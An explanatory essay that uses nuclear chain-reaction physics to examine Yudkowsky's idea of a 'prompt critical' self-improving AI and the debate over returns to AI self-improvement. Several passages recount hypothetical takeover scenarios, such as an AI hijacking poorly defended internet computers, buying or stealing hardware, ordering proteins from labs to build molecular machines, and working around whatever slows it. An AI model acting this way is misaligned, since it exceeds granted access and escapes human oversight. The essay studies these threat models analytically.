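# Prompt criticality and the intelligence explosion: when AI self-improvement would sustain itself

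## How a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, and what delayed neutrons change

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good and his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could also surpass them at designing its successor. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Much of the dispute since has been about how much improvement each round of redesign yields, and how soon the next round can use it.

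Physicists can measure the same two unknowns in a nuclear chain reaction. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky used a chain reaction to illustrate Good's argument and borrowed the term "prompt critical" from reactor physics for the fast case. The term is hard to understand without the physics.

### The multiplication factor

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. If at least one of those splits another nucleus, the reaction continues. Most of the engineering goes into limiting how many neutrons are lost. *Neutronic Reactor* (Fermi, 1955), a patent that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard filed in 1944, lists four ways to lose a neutron: uranium can absorb it without splitting, the surrounding graphite can absorb it, impurities can absorb it, or it can leak out of the structure. The graphite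 serves as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. In the patent's uranium and graphite system, about 72 of every 100 fast neutrons remain after slowing down and enter uranium, where they produce 100 new ones.

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. After n generations, a population of N neutrons becomes N × kⁿ.

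If k is below 1, each chain eventually dies out. A single stray neutron leads on average to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. That makes 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so new chains are always starting, and a subcritical pile settles at a steady level of activity that rises as k approaches 1. At k = 1 the reaction just sustains itself, and physicists call the pile critical. Above 1 the pile is supercritical, and the neutron population grows exponentially until something lowers k.

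Fermi's team used the rise in neutron activity below criticality to predict the critical point before they reached it. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how they placed an indium foil near the centre of the growing pile every night and measured the next morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The foil gave 42 counts a minute at the 15th layer of bricks, 470 at the 36th, 1,940 at the 47th and 12,400 at the 54th. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count, so the result would approach zero as the count approached infinity. His curve reached zero at about the 56th layer, and the team built 57 layers.

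### Chicago Pile-1

Chicago Pile-1 was the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction. It stood in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium and contained about 40,000 graphite bricks, many of them drilled to hold lumps of uranium metal or uranium oxide. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, slid into slots in the pile, and any one of them was enough to keep k below 1.

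On 2 December 1942 the team removed all but one of the cadmium strips, then drew out the last one in steps. After each step the neutron level rose and flattened out. In Yudkowsky's retelling, at 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the last strip out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the trace on the recorder would "climb and continue to climb". With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

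Fermi reports that with the cadmium fully out, the intensity rose "approximately at the rate of a factor of 2 every minute", and the Fermi patent also gives a doubling time of about one minute. In the popular version of the first run, the neutron level instead doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. That makes 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000 times, which is the figure given in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Fermi also mentions a relaxation time of about two minutes, which is the time to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). A later writer may have mistaken this for the doubling time, or the rod may not have been all the way out on the first run, which would have slowed the growth.

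The 28-minute figure is also doubtful. In its history of the event, Argonne National Laboratory says the team achieved a self-sustaining reaction at 3:53 p.m. and that this "had taken 28 minutes", which puts the interval before the success rather than after it. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) reports that the pile ran critical for 4.5 minutes, at about half a watt. At one doubling a minute, the neutrons would multiply about 270 million times in 28 minutes, but only about 23 times in 4.5 minutes. The figure of 16,000 is therefore best treated as legend. The physics needs only the value of k and a doubling time of roughly a minute, which both come from Fermi's own reports.

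### Why the growth was so slow

A minute is a surprisingly long doubling time. At k = 1.0006, a neutron population needs about 1,155 generations to double (ln 2 divided by ln 1.0006). The Fermi patent gives 0.0015 seconds as the normal time in graphite from a neutron's birth in one fission to the birth of its successors in the next. At that rate, the pile's neutron population should have doubled in 1.7 seconds.

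It took some 35 times longer because a few of the neutrons are released late. Prompt neutrons leave the splitting nucleus within about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, according to the review *Nuclear fission* (2026). The fragments of the nucleus are unstable and decay over the following seconds and minutes. In a small fraction of these decays, the new nucleus has enough energy to emit a neutron. These delayed neutrons make up about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235.

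Many different fragments produce them, each at its own pace. DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a training handbook from the US Department of Energy, sorts them into six groups with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. The next page of the handbook, DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, puts the average delay at 12.5 seconds and works out what this does to the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. For a reactor whose prompt neutrons need 0.00005 seconds per generation, the average over all neutrons is

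0.9935 × 0.00005 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.0813 s.

Nearly all of that comes from the second term. Delayed neutrons make up less than one percent of the total, but they lengthen the average generation more than a thousandfold. Graphite's slower prompt neutrons hardly change the result. With 0.0015 seconds in the first term, the average is 0.083 seconds, so doubling takes 1,155 generations, or about 95 seconds.

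Averaging the six groups of delayed neutrons is a little crude, because they do not contribute equally to a growing population. Treating each group separately lowers the predicted doubling time to about 77 seconds. Fermi's relaxation time of two minutes corresponds to a doubling time of 83 seconds, and his other statement to about 60. That is good agreement, given the instruments of 1942 and the round numbers in a report. Fermi also attributed the slow growth to the delayed neutrons.

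### Critical without being prompt critical

The average generation time gives the right growth rate for Chicago Pile-1 but obscures the role of delayed neutrons. At k = 1.0006, 10,000 neutrons in the pile produce 10,006 successors, of which about 65 are delayed and 9,941 are prompt. For prompt neutrons alone, k is 0.994, so they could not sustain the reaction by themselves. (Yudkowsky rounds the delayed share to 0.6% and gets 0.9946.) A chain of prompt neutrons in this pile averages about 170 neutrons before it stops.

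Before each chain stops, it leaves behind fission fragments that will later release, on average, 1.10 delayed neutrons. Each of those starts another chain of about 170. The reaction in the pile therefore grows by about 10% per round of delayed neutrons, and each round takes about 12.5 seconds because the fragments must first decay. A reactor in this state is critical but not prompt critical. Its reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going, so it can grow no faster than they arrive.

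According to *Nuclear fission*, working reactors are normally designed to be subcritical on prompt neutrons alone, so they need delayed neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. This also made Chicago Pile-1 easy to control. Fermi found that the relaxation time was about four hours when a control strip was one centimetre from its critical position. An operator could hold the power steady by hand, occasionally moving the strip a centimetre or two, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure.

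A chain reaction reaches prompt criticality when the prompt neutrons can sustain it without the delayed ones. If 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed, this requires k × 0.9935 = 1, or k ≈ 1.0065, which is 0.0065 above the critical point of k = 1. Chicago Pile-1 exceeded the critical point by less than a tenth of that margin.

Yudkowsky writes that a pile with k = 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling at that k takes 1,155 generations, so each generation would have to last about 0.09 milliseconds, which is realistic for many reactors. *Key Characteristics of Prompt Neutrons*, a reactor-physics reference page, gives a typical prompt neutron lifetime of the order of 0.1 milliseconds for reactors that run on slow neutrons, and DOE gives about the same for water-moderated reactors. But Fermi's pile used graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than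 water does relative to the number it scatters, so a neutron can travel for longer before it is captured. A lifetime of 1 millisecond, a figure often given for graphite piles, leads to a doubling time of 1.2 seconds, and the 1.5 milliseconds in the Fermi patent leads to 1.7 seconds. Yudkowsky's figure is thus more than ten times too fast for the pile he was describing. His point still holds, since a doubling time of 1.7 seconds means a thousandfold rise in 17 seconds, but the delayed neutrons slowed this pile by a factor of tens, not hundreds.

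### Past the delayed share

Below prompt criticality, raising k speeds up the reaction more than proportionally, because the prompt chains get longer and each one leaves more delayed neutrons behind. A delayed neutron leads to 1.10 others in the next round at k = 1.0006, about 1.9 at 1.003, and about 12 at 1.006. At 1.0065, the prompt chains can continue indefinitely.

The Fermi patent gives worked examples on both sides of this point. The table below adds the measured behaviour of Chicago Pile-1 and converts each growth rate into a doubling time, or vice versa.

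| k | Growth in one second | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 (Chicago Pile-1, measured) | 1.2% | about 60 s |
| 1.001 | 3.6% | about 20 s |
| 1.01 | more than 3 times | about 0.6 s or less |
| 1.02 | 1,100 times | 0.1 s |
| 1.03 | 700,000 times | 0.05 s |

Fermi's inputs were rough. He assumed an average delay of 5 seconds in the slow case, and he seems to have used a delayed share of about 1% in the fast ones. That share is in line with an early measurement reproduced in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project. Using 12.5 seconds and 0.65% instead makes the slow case slower and the fast cases faster, so the real jump is larger than the one in the table. The doubling time at k = 1.001 becomes about 48 seconds, and the growth at k = 1.02 becomes about 7,000-fold each second.

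The average generation time does not predict how fast the reaction grows above prompt criticality. At k = 1.01, an average of 0.083 seconds would give a doubling time of nearly six seconds, about ten times too long, because the average includes the wait for delayed neutrons, which the reaction no longer needs in order to grow. Someone who had timed the pile only at low values of k and extended the trend would overestimate the doubling time in much the same way.

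In their patent, Fermi and Szilard wanted k never to go materially above 1.01, since the growth "could then be so fast as to be uncontrollable", and recommended a maximum of about 1.005. The simplest safeguard was to build the reactor too small to exceed the limit even with every absorber removed. *Critical Assemblies* (2021), a history of early experiments at Los Alamos, notes that a weapon, by contrast, must operate in the region where prompt neutrons alone sustain the growth, and that all the reactors of the period, including Chicago Pile-1, ran below it. Physicists did not have enough enriched uranium to test a prompt chain reaction directly until early 1945.

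The speed of a chain reaction thus depends on the gain per generation and on how long that gain takes to arrive. In a simple loop, the doubling time is the generation time multiplied by ln 2/ln k, so halving the delay speeds up growth about as much as doubling a small excess of k over 1. In uranium, a fast loop and a slow one run together, and k determines whether the fast loop can sustain the reaction without the slow one. On Fermi's figures, raising k from 1.001 to 1.02, a change of less than 2%, makes the reaction double 200 times as fast.

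## What Yudkowsky meant by a prompt-critical AI

Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear pile years before he described an AI as "prompt critical". In the early versions, he mainly wanted to show that a small change can push a process past a threshold. In 2013 he added a claim about speed, which needs different evidence.

### A threshold of criticality

The comparison goes back at least to *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in August 2006 and published in 2008. He wrote that an AI might "make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching some threshold of ...". He recalled that in 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of work, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", nine years before the reactor Chicago Pile-1 ran.

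Yudkowsky told the story of the pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), one of a series of blog posts in which he debated the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson. He stressed that one more layer of bricks can make a great difference if it raises k from 0.9994 to 1.0006. He suggested that someone looking at a self-improving AI from far enough away could ask for its "average neutron multiplication factor". It would have to be an average because no two improvements are alike. A programmer can make a given improvement to a given line of code only once and must then find another, while fission repeats the same process over and over. He therefore did not expect an AI to grow along the smooth, calculable curve of a uranium pile.

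A commenter named Tyrrell replied that Fermi had a precise model, which he used to predict that something would happen between layers 56 and 57. Yudkowsky had no such model, whereas Hanson claimed to predict from established theory. The objection is fair, because the pile proves that a gradual change can lead to a threshold, but it gives no reason to think that AI research has one and no way to locate it if it does. Yudkowsky conceded much of this in 2013, when he wrote that nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to predict the critical point as Fermi did.

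### Gains that pay for further gains

A process can have such a threshold only if its output feeds back into it. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) explains this requirement with bonds. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond paying $500 a year raises their income to $100,500, where it stays. Someone who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest increases their holdings by 4% a year, doubling them in about 18 years. Yudkowsky compares the single bond to a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) optimising its own code. The compiler gets faster once, and a second pass brings no further improvement.

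Yudkowsky proposes telling a strong loop from a weak one by adding to the stock from outside and seeing whether production speeds up. At the time, computing power doubled roughly every 18 months. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the past or future would change the 18 months by only a month or so. On that guess, better computers did little to speed up the design of better computers. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a machine from 1998. Yudkowsky thought a cluster of old machines would do, but said he would accept correction from anyone who worked at Intel.

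He then imagined that the engineers themselves ran as software on the chips they designed. The first doubling of chip speed takes them 18 months. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the total never exceeds 36 months. If y is the time the engineers have experienced and t is calendar time, then, in suitable units,

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

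The solution goes to infinity at the date C. Yudkowsky did not believe that a physical system could do this, and he called the set-up unrealistic. He used it to illustrate how much a strong loop changes the shape of growth. Chips from six doublings ahead would speed up these engineers by a factor of 64. Hanson commented that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models usually include, and that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating. They agreed on the second point, since Yudkowsky also held that a loop with poor enough returns grows more slowly than the process it started from.

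In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he went further and argued that almost every such loop either peters out or runs away, and he called the second outcome "AI go FOOM". He thought growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate. In one of his examples, an AI on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then rents a great deal of computing power, or takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Ten thousand times as much hardware might speed up its work only tenfold, but every later improvement would also run on all of that hardware and so lead to more further improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can make the pile supercritical without changing how any neutron behaves.

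Yudkowsky thought an AI was unlikely to improve at a human speed, because human speeds are a small part of the possible range. One reader answered that an AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people do the early work and build its parts. Fermi's pile did grow at a human speed, because its growth depended on delayed neutrons. If an AI's progress depends in the same way on human staff or new chips, it could grow at a human pace over a wide range of returns.

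### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

By 2013 Yudkowsky was calling the loop cognitive reinvestment, which means using an intelligence's output to make that intelligence, or its successor, more capable. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses k as a metaphor for the return on this reinvestment and describes three possible outcomes.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests work w in itself gains only log(w), and if it reinvests that gain, log(w + log(w)). With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the first return is 4.61. Reinvesting raises it to 4.65, and all later rounds together add less than 0.001. In the accompanying scenario, engineers build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it discovers much less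 than he did because the easy discoveries are gone. Millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one. People remain cheaper to employ, and attempts to enhance human intelligence also fail. Chip makers stop building factories because faster chips are hardly more useful than old ones, and life goes on much as before for centuries.

"Intelligence combustion" is the case where k is slightly above 1. The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest their gains, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, nothing suggests that silicon would behave differently from brains. A single AI would also contribute little beside an economy of seven billion people, so most progress in AI would still come from the economy as a whole. AIs would take over more of the world's cognitive work as they got cheaper, and growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky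 attributes this position roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. Combustion would still be fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky cites a prediction by Hanson that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year, which he thinks would give people some chance to react.

In the "intelligence explosion", prompt k is far above 1. Yudkowsky expects high returns partly because of how human intelligence evolved, and partly because people have never been able to reinvest their inventions in larger or faster brains. In his scenario, the first AI with sustainable returns quickly rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware. By the time these gains run out, it can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It then uses the proteins to build molecular machines,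 which build much faster processors. The protein-folding detail is now dated, because DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised program that did not improve itself, has largely solved structure prediction for single proteins.

### What the definition requires

Yudkowsky calls the AI in this last scenario "prompt critical" because it can reinvest its gains on short timescales "without the need to build new chip factories first". Gains that require new chip factories are like delayed neutrons. If an AI designs a better chip, later AIs can't benefit until someone builds the factory and makes the chips, whereas an AI that finds a faster algorithm can use it almost at once.

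An AI can be prompt critical only if its output improves an AI. Yudkowsky sets few limits on what counts as improvement. An AI may rewrite its own code, write a successor, build a better chip factory or earn money to pay for server time. Toby Ord uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" just as broadly in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including for cases where people still do almost all the work. Yudkowsky rejects stricter definitions, including one that requires a rise in the system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. Under that definition, an isolated system can improve only logarithmically with time. He accepts the proof of this limit but denies that it matters, because a machine could invent powerful technology without meeting the definition.

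The gains must also be large enough to make another round of improvement possible. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought the key issue was whether a given increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. A compiler that can speed itself up only once does not meet this condition.

As for how short the rounds have to be, Yudkowsky gives no figure, only the contrast with chip factories.

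Finally, the AI must already have access to everything it needs for the next round of improvement. In the scenario, this means its own code and computers that it can rent or break into. Yudkowsky expects the immediately accessible improvements to run out, and the laboratories then give the AI a second fast route. Without them, even a prompt-critical AI would improve quickly for a while and then have to wait for new factories. The laboratory step is the most speculative part of the scenario, because its molecular machines remain hypothetical.

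### The size of a return and its speed

"Prompt k far above 1" therefore combines the claims that each round returns a lot and that the rounds are short. In uranium the two hardly need separating, because prompt generations are so short that any return above the prompt threshold soon leads to very fast growth. But a round of AI improvement could take anything from hours to years. The table shows how long capability would take to double if every round brought the same gain and took the same time.

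| Gain per round | One round takes two years | One round takes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5 years | 51 days |
| 100% | 2 years | 1 week |

A loop that gains only 10% per round but completes a round every week doubles 14 times as fast as one that doubles every two years. Yudkowsky's three cases leave out two of the combinations in the table. Large gains might arrive slowly, as with much better chips from new factories, and small ones quickly, as with a stream of minor software improvements. He acknowledges that his cases lie on a spectrum that combines several dimensions, which could vary independently. Evidence of high returns therefore doesn't show that an explosion would be fast, and the self-improvement of an AI that can test a new idea every hour will still die out if its ideas stop producing enough further improvement.

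### Where the comparison with uranium ends

Yudkowsky used the pile as a simple process to introduce a more complicated one, not as evidence. "No argument by analogy is intended", he writes in a footnote. Uranium bricks will not try to push out a cadmium rod, he points out, but an AI that pursued its own improvement might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down. He therefore thinks the problem is closer to economics than to physics, and he named the paper after microeconomics, the study of how rational agents seek the best return on what they invest.

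The remark about the rod also affects how far one can trust the division into fast and slow loops. The delayed share of neutrons from uranium-235 is fixed by nature, but an AI might reduce its dependence on slow inputs by getting more out of existing chips instead of waiting for better ones. An AI held back by slow hardware would have a reason to look for such improvements, but it would succeed only if they existed, and Yudkowsky's comparison cannot show whether they do.

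He also asks only how quickly an AI could improve if it were trying to do so as fast as possible and met only the obstacles that already exist in the world. He sets aside the possibility that the AI prefers to go slowly or that a monitoring regime stops it, arguing that nobody would need such precautions if the maximum speed were low anyway. He thinks whether a fast explosion would be bad depends on the AI's goals.

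### How little intelligence might be enough

In I. J. Good's account, the intelligence explosion begins with a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thinks a less capable machine would be enough, and asks how capable it would have to be.

Yudkowsky compares natural selection with human engineering. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human beings after something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers understand what they are doing far better but can try far fewer designs, and in about sixty years of work on AI they had not started an intelligence explosion. An AI might fall between the two. It could be less intelligent than a computer scientist but try many more ideas, and it could search more efficiently than evolution. Unlike either, it could also use each improvement immediately in its search for the next, whereas the intelligence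 of *Homo erectus* was not used to design *Homo sapiens*.

The opposite possibility is that improvements by such an AI never add up to much. Yudkowsky writes that mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice. In that case, people would have to keep improving the AI without its help until it could do computer science about as well as they can.

The upper end of his range is an AI equivalent to von Neumann, running fast and in many parallel copies. If such an AI could not build something better than itself, he argues, people could not either. His median estimate for the starting point is well above an improved compiler but significantly below the fast, parallel von Neumann. He bases this mostly on ignorance, which spreads the probability over a wide range and leaves little near either end. He had been more specific in *Hard Takeoff*, where he expected the main explosion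 once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject, though he allowed that the process might start earlier.

Researchers keep building programs that search more, or search more intelligently, than any before them, and none had set off an intelligence explosion by 2013. Yudkowsky applies Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. Under this rule, after 50 such advances without an explosion, the chance that the next one starts an explosion is 1 in 52, or about 2%, but the chance of at least one explosion in the next 50 advances is about half. This supports his general conclusion that any particular advance is unlikely to start an explosion and that some later one might. The exact numbers mean little because nobody has a principled way to count advances, and the rule assumes that each carries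 the same chance, which is hard to believe if AI systems are getting better at AI research.

### One project or the whole economy

Even a fast explosion need not happen inside a single AI. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky described a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the first mind to reach a key threshold, such as the point where its self-improvement becomes critical. In the 2013 paper, he describes the conditions for this more carefully, as two extremes.

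In the local extreme, a few secretive projects build AIs so different that an improvement to one doesn't help the others. One project then finds a basic algorithmic improvement that pushes its AI past the threshold, and the AI can spread onto more hardware while still acting as a single system. In the global extreme, many similar AIs trade improvements, and the owner of a good idea earns more by selling it than by keeping it. Most of any one AI's improvement comes from outside it. The whole economy of AIs may grow explosively even though no part of it could alone.

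Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with countries and apes. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's, at about 8% a year compared with 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. But chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because human genes did not spread to them. A global explosion might leave people in the chimpanzees' position, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

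Yudkowsky leans towards the local extreme, mainly because he expects large returns. If a simple trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no competitor would find it in the same five seconds. A lesser reason was the diversity of AI designs in 2013. Hanson had argued that successful designs would become more alike, and Yudkowsky admitted that this argument and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had made him take the global case more seriously. The field has since moved in the direction Hanson expected, at least in architecture. Almost all leading language models are now variants of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

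The five-second example depends on speed at least as much as on the size of the return. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential curve, one a week behind the other. The leader is about 1.3% ahead if capability doubles every year, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every day. With daily doubling, a rival who needs a week to copy an idea will stay that far behind. A prompt-critical AI could therefore turn a small lead into a decisive one only if its capability doubled faster than its ideas reached its competitors.

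## Arguments from evolution, history and computer science about the size of the returns

An AI could build such a lead only if each round of self-improvement returned enough to support the next. When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in 2008, they had almost no data on the productivity of AI research, so they argued from what people already knew about brains, economies and algorithms. Philosophers have since added similar arguments.

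### Why the returns might be logarithmic

The case for small returns comes from computer science. In many problems, the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that tries every move needs about 35 times as much computation to look one more move ahead. If designing a better AI is like this, each equal step of improvement will take many times more computation than the last. Yudkowsky gives this as the argument for an "intelligence fizzle".

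His formula gives the gain from work w as log(w) at first and log(w + log(w)) after reinvestment, and it behaves much the same way when w is larger. With natural logarithms, increasing w from 100 to 1,000 raises the first gain by only 2.3, to 6.908. Reinvestment raises the gain to 6.915, and the next round adds less than 0.00001.

The example adds improvement to work, so it assumes that one unit of improvement is worth one unit of work. It also lets the AI do its thousand units of work only once. A more realistic AI would keep working. Suppose its capability is the natural logarithm of all the work W it has done so far, and it works at a rate equal to its capability:

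dW/dt = ln W.

This AI never stops improving, but it still fizzles. Starting from W = 1,000, it takes about 78,000 units of time to double its capability and another 38 billion to double it again.

If each unit of improvement instead makes the AI work e times as fast, the exponential cancels the logarithm, the equation becomes dW/dt = W, and the work done grows exponentially. If each unit makes the AI e² times as fast, the equation is dW/dt = W², and W goes to infinity in a finite time, as it did for Yudkowsky's imaginary chip engineers. All three cases have the same logarithmic curve but differ in how much a unit of improvement speeds up the search for the next one, which the theory of hard problems does not specify.

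The same difficulty affects some of the evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If each doubling of computing power added 60 points, for example, ten doublings would add 600 points and raise the odds of beating the original program about 32-fold. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much a program could contribute to designing its successor.

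Better algorithms can also improve performance without more computation. Finding a name in an unsorted list of a million takes about 500,000 comparisons on average, while binary search finds it in a sorted list in at most 20. Many problems have no known shortcut of this kind, despite decades of research, and nobody knows how much designing AI systems resembles those problems.

Returns can be measured by the quality of one answer or by the amount of research that many AIs do together. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, assume by default that research effort rises in proportion to the computing power available to run AI researchers. A commenter objected that OpenAI's own results show accuracy rising only linearly with exponential increases in computation. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel instead of doing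 one task more accurately. He added that a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept less and less able engineers, whereas every copy of its best researcher is as good as the original. The commenter agreed that a few copies would increase output roughly in proportion, but thought that a company of clones would share blind spots. Kirk-Giannini's reply answers much of the objection about accuracy, but it doesn't establish how many copies can work together before they get in each other's way or repeat each other's mistakes.

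### What natural selection needed to produce human intelligence

Yudkowsky's main evidence against logarithmic returns is human evolution. Natural selection also had to search an enormous space of possible designs, yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the usual dates, the earlier transition took somewhat over two million years and the later one about 1.6 million. If the later one had taken ten times as long as the earlier, it would have lasted over 20 million years. Brain volume rose from roughly 450 to 900 cubic centimetres in the first transition and to about 1,350 in the second.

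Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", though he reaches roughly the same conclusion in a longer analysis. One weakness is that elapsed time does not measure the strength of selection. If hominids competed mainly with one another, intelligence may have become more valuable as their rivals became more intelligent. Selection for it would then have been stronger in the later period, so returns could have been diminishing even if the intervals were similar.

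Yudkowsky also devotes a section of his paper to a selection effect. Only an intelligent species can ask how hard it was to become intelligent, so people would find a successful lineage in their past even if its success was a fluke. The physicist Brandon Carter, and later Hanson, worked out the likely timing of such flukes. Suppose several very unlikely steps must all occur before a planet becomes uninhabitable. On the rare planets where they do, the steps take about equally long on average, even if some are much harder than others, so similar intervals would prove nothing about difficulty. But a handful of such steps over the history of life on Earth would be hundreds of millions of years apart, and the hominid transitions took about two million years each. Those transitions were therefore probably not flukes of this kind, although an earlier fluke may have made them possible.

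Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Humans are vastly better than chimpanzees at science and technology, although human brains are only about three times as large. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or passing on culture, so it left easy improvements in these abilities unused, and a fairly small change could have a huge effect. Humans are also better at the tasks that chimpanzees did evolve to do, but by much less. Nor does evolution select for skills that only distant descendants will need. AI developers deliberately optimise for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements along the way.

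He was mainly arguing against a sudden jump in AI capability, but his point also weakens the estimate of returns. If human abilities grew quickly because evolution had barely selected for them before, their growth shows the returns in an unexploited field, and the returns to further work on abilities that developers already pursue could be much lower. His point does not restore the logarithmic argument, though, because a blind process still produced scientists from apes within a few million years. The objection is also weaker for abilities that AI developers have neglected. If they began training systems for AI research only after long training them for other purposes, they might find easy gains there too.

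### Human progress with unchanged brains

The world economy has grown without running away, which seems to support modest returns, but Yudkowsky argues that people could not make the most important improvement, which was to their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all produced gains that compounded, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could make all three improvements, so he expects its growth to be far steeper than anything in human history.

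The difference is smaller than this suggests, because people have used their discoveries to support *more* brains. Farming fed larger populations, which made more discoveries, some of which raised the food supply again. This loop is slow, because a new generation of thinkers takes decades to grow up. Writing, schools and computers also made each brain more productive. But human history contains no clear case of people using their discoveries to build better minds, so we can't use it to estimate the returns from doing so.

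Thorstad thinks that discoveries will get harder to make as the easy ones run out, however good the researcher is. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where even a better angler is eventually left with the fish that are harder to catch. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad calls the depletion of easy discoveries "a feature of problems, not agents", though he concedes that an AI might cope better with the growing amount that researchers have to learn.

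His example closest to AI is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research effort needed to do so rose eighteenfold. That is a large fall in productivity, but it means each of the roughly 21 doublings needed only about 15% more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the research effort, as it might if chips did the research, effort would have risen much faster than difficulty, and the doublings would have come faster and faster.

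The chip record therefore counts against an explosion only if better hardware adds little to research. Thorstad also argues that it adds little. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Most people would agree, but an explosion doesn't need returns anywhere near that high. On the figures above, each doubling would have sped up the next one if it had increased useful research by more than about 15%.

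### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the clearest statement of what an explosion requires. Under his proportionality thesis, a designer's ability to design intelligent systems always grows in proportion to its own intelligence. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each machine designs another 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd machine will be a little over a thousand times as intelligent as the people.

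A small shortfall is enough to prevent this. If the gains are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on, each nine-tenths of the last, intelligence never reaches three times its starting level. The thesis must therefore hold at least approximately over many generations. The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes.

Chalmers expects a 10% gain in the relevant capacities to bring a gain of significantly more than 10% in the next generation, and he supports this with a single comparison. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that it was enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing of importance.

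Thorstad objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Even someone who expects returns to fall steeply can accept that they were high in Turing's day. He also thinks Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't design a computer. Chalmers allows that another capacity could replace intelligence in his argument. Thorstad replies that the example still fails if that capacity is design ability, because Turing was probably vastly better than an average person at designing computers, and it is doubtful whether the machines he designed could design anything.

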